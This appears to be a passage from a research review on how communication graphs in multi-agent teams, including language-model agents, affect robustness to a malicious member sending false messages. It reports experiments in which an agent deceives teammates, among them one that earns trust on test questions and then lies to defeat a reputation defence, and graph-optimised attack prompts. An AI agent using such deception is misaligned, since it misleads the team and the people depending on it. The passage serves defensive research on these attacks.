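A protocol with more links lets a false message reach more agents, but it also gives each of those agents more messages to compare it with. Broadcast may therefore be safer than a sparse graph if agents check the messages against each other, though agents that only average them gain little from the extra messages.

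Sparse graphs can also fail when broadcast does not. If the attacker controls agents 1, 4 and 7 in the circle with four neighbours each, every honest agent receives two false messages out of four, and the vote is tied. Under broadcast, the same three senders lose the vote at every honest agent, but a fourth compromised sender would tie it everywhere.

An honest hub with eight incoming messages can also outvote three false ones, but each member hears only the hub and cannot outvote it.

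Counting messages overstates the evidence if the senders cannot observe the same thing. Neighbours are more likely to have overlapping views, so two messages from nearby agents may provide better evidence than six from distant ones. An agent in the ring can also use its own observation as a third vote. Relaying messages, as in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds copies of each message but no new observations.

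### Where the calculation misleads

The same total shift can cause very different amounts of harm once agents choose an action. Suppose each agent brakes when its value passes 1. After the first round, no agents brake under broadcast, but two do in the ring. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, eight brake under broadcast and still only two in the ring.

If an agent's response instead grows with its value but levels off at 1, the total response is 2 for the two ring agents and 4 for the eight broadcast agents. The ring now looks safer than broadcast, whereas it looked worse with a braking threshold of 1. A trained policy can respond in either way depending on the situation, so these totals are not enough to rank the protocols by lost reward.

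The majority calculation assumes that honest agents are right, or at least rarely make the same mistake. Suppose eight senders report whether a road is clear, one of them always lies, and each honest sender is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The false answer gets at least half the votes if at least three of the seven honest senders are also wrong. This happens 2.6 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the same fog misleads all seven at once.

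A malicious message can also affect agents through other agents' actions. If a false message makes agent 2 brake, the car behind it must brake too, whatever messages that car receives. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues treat this as a separate way to attack a team, in which an adversary uses its own actions to put the other agents in situations they handle badly. Therefore, although the message reaches only two agents in the ring's first round, it can affect more before the next exchange. Where only one receiver acts on the message, that receiver's actions can also affect the other eight agents if they depend on a machine it controls.

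### Experiments that vary who hears whom

The closest experimental match to the calculation comes from language models. Abedini and colleagues ran teams of six agents and instructed one agent in each team to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. They kept the questions and the attacker's instructions the same but varied the communication graph and the attacker's position in it. They considered only questions that every honest agent answered correctly by the end without an attacker. They counted an attack on an honest agent as successful if the agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

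Averaged over six models and two sets of questions, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time from the hub, 33 per cent under broadcast and 24 per cent from an ordinary member of a team with a hub. The formulas predict this order. When fitted to rounds 0 to 7, the averaging model explained between 77 and 97 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs in rounds 8 to 10, depending on which of the six models and which set of questions was used. The experiment did not include a ring.

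The same study tested a defence in which agents first answered ten test questions, and the system then told everyone how far to trust each agent. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attack's success rate from 19 to 2 per cent. But an attacker that earned trust by answering the test questions correctly and then lied succeeded 83 per cent of the time, far more often than with no defence. Continuing to check answers at random reduced that to 35 per cent.

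*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) compared broadcast and a hub in a game for four language models. Each player sends one word, then hunts a stag or a hare. Stag hunters earn 10 points each if all four players hunt the stag, and nothing otherwise. A hare hunter always earns 3. The malicious player says "stag" but hunts the hare.

| Protocol and liar's position | Honest players' choices to hunt the stag | Honest players' points per round |
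|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 50% | 1.5 |
| Hub, liar is an ordinary member | 28% | 2.2 |
| Hub, liar is the hub | 13% | 2.6 |

El Mir and colleagues' results do not strongly support their conclusion that a hub compounds the damage. With a hub and no liar, players hunted the stag only 24 per cent of the time when they were told that they could not see everyone's messages. Under broadcast without a liar, they did so 89 per cent of the time. Adding the liar lowered cooperation by 39 points under broadcast and by at most 11 with a hub. Hunting the stag is also a losing choice when one player always hunts the hare, and the honest players with a hub gave up on it sooner and earned more than those under broadcast.

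The warning about hidden messages probably caused most of the difference between the protocols. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, and removed the number of players from the instructions, cooperation without a liar was 100 per cent in a ring and 88 per cent with a hub. They did not test a ring with a liar. A fair comparison must therefore control what agents are told about the protocol as well as which messages they receive.

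Other studies disagree on whether dense graphs are safer. Li and colleagues found in customer-service tests that an altered link did more harm in a chain than in a fully connected team. *Agents Under Siege* (2025) found the opposite with prompts optimised to exploit the graph, which succeeded about 78 per cent of the time in a fully connected team and about 60 per cent in a chain. The attacks differ enough to explain the disagreement, because extra links help receivers correct one false message but also give more routes to an attacker who plans around the graph.

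The task can also change which team structure is safest. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) kept the agents' roles and private memories the same and gave the teams harmful requests, which is a different threat from a lying member. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, teams completed 15.9 per cent of the harmful tasks in a chain, 13.6 per cent when fully connected and 9.1 per cent with a hub. On a set of browser tasks, the fully connected team was the safest of the three.

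### What is missing for trained teams

No published experiment appears to have sent the same malicious message through different protocols in otherwise matched teams trained by reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues attacked each system on a different task, and Ma and colleagues changed the flow of messages by retraining the agents. In 2026, Standen and colleagues compared teams that differed in the content of their messages, not in their links. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) compared communication ranges, but with randomly failing links instead of false messages. In one task, agents at several of these ranges performed better with the failures than without them.

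CommNet would suit a controlled test, because the local version described by Sukhbaatar and colleagues changes only which agents' states each agent averages. An experimenter could train nine-agent teams with broadcast, a ring and a hub, keeping the task, network size and training time the same. Each team would need a run without an attack and one without messages, since a team that barely uses its messages will look robust.

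Switching the protocol after training would keep the networks identical, but the agents would receive averages unlike any they had trained on. Training separate networks for each protocol avoids this but adds more random variation. In the 2016 traffic results on four junctions, the failure rate with broadcast had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two protocols would require about 23 training runs of each, compared with the five that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used.

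In the first test, the same agent should send the same false message under each protocol, first once and then repeatedly. A second test should train a new attacker against each protocol for the same length of time, because the most harmful message in a ring may be harmless under broadcast. The ring should run with one round and with four, to separate the effect of fewer listeners from that of slower spread. Repeating every test with a median in place of the mean would show whether the extra messages agents receive under broadcast make up for the false message reaching more of them.
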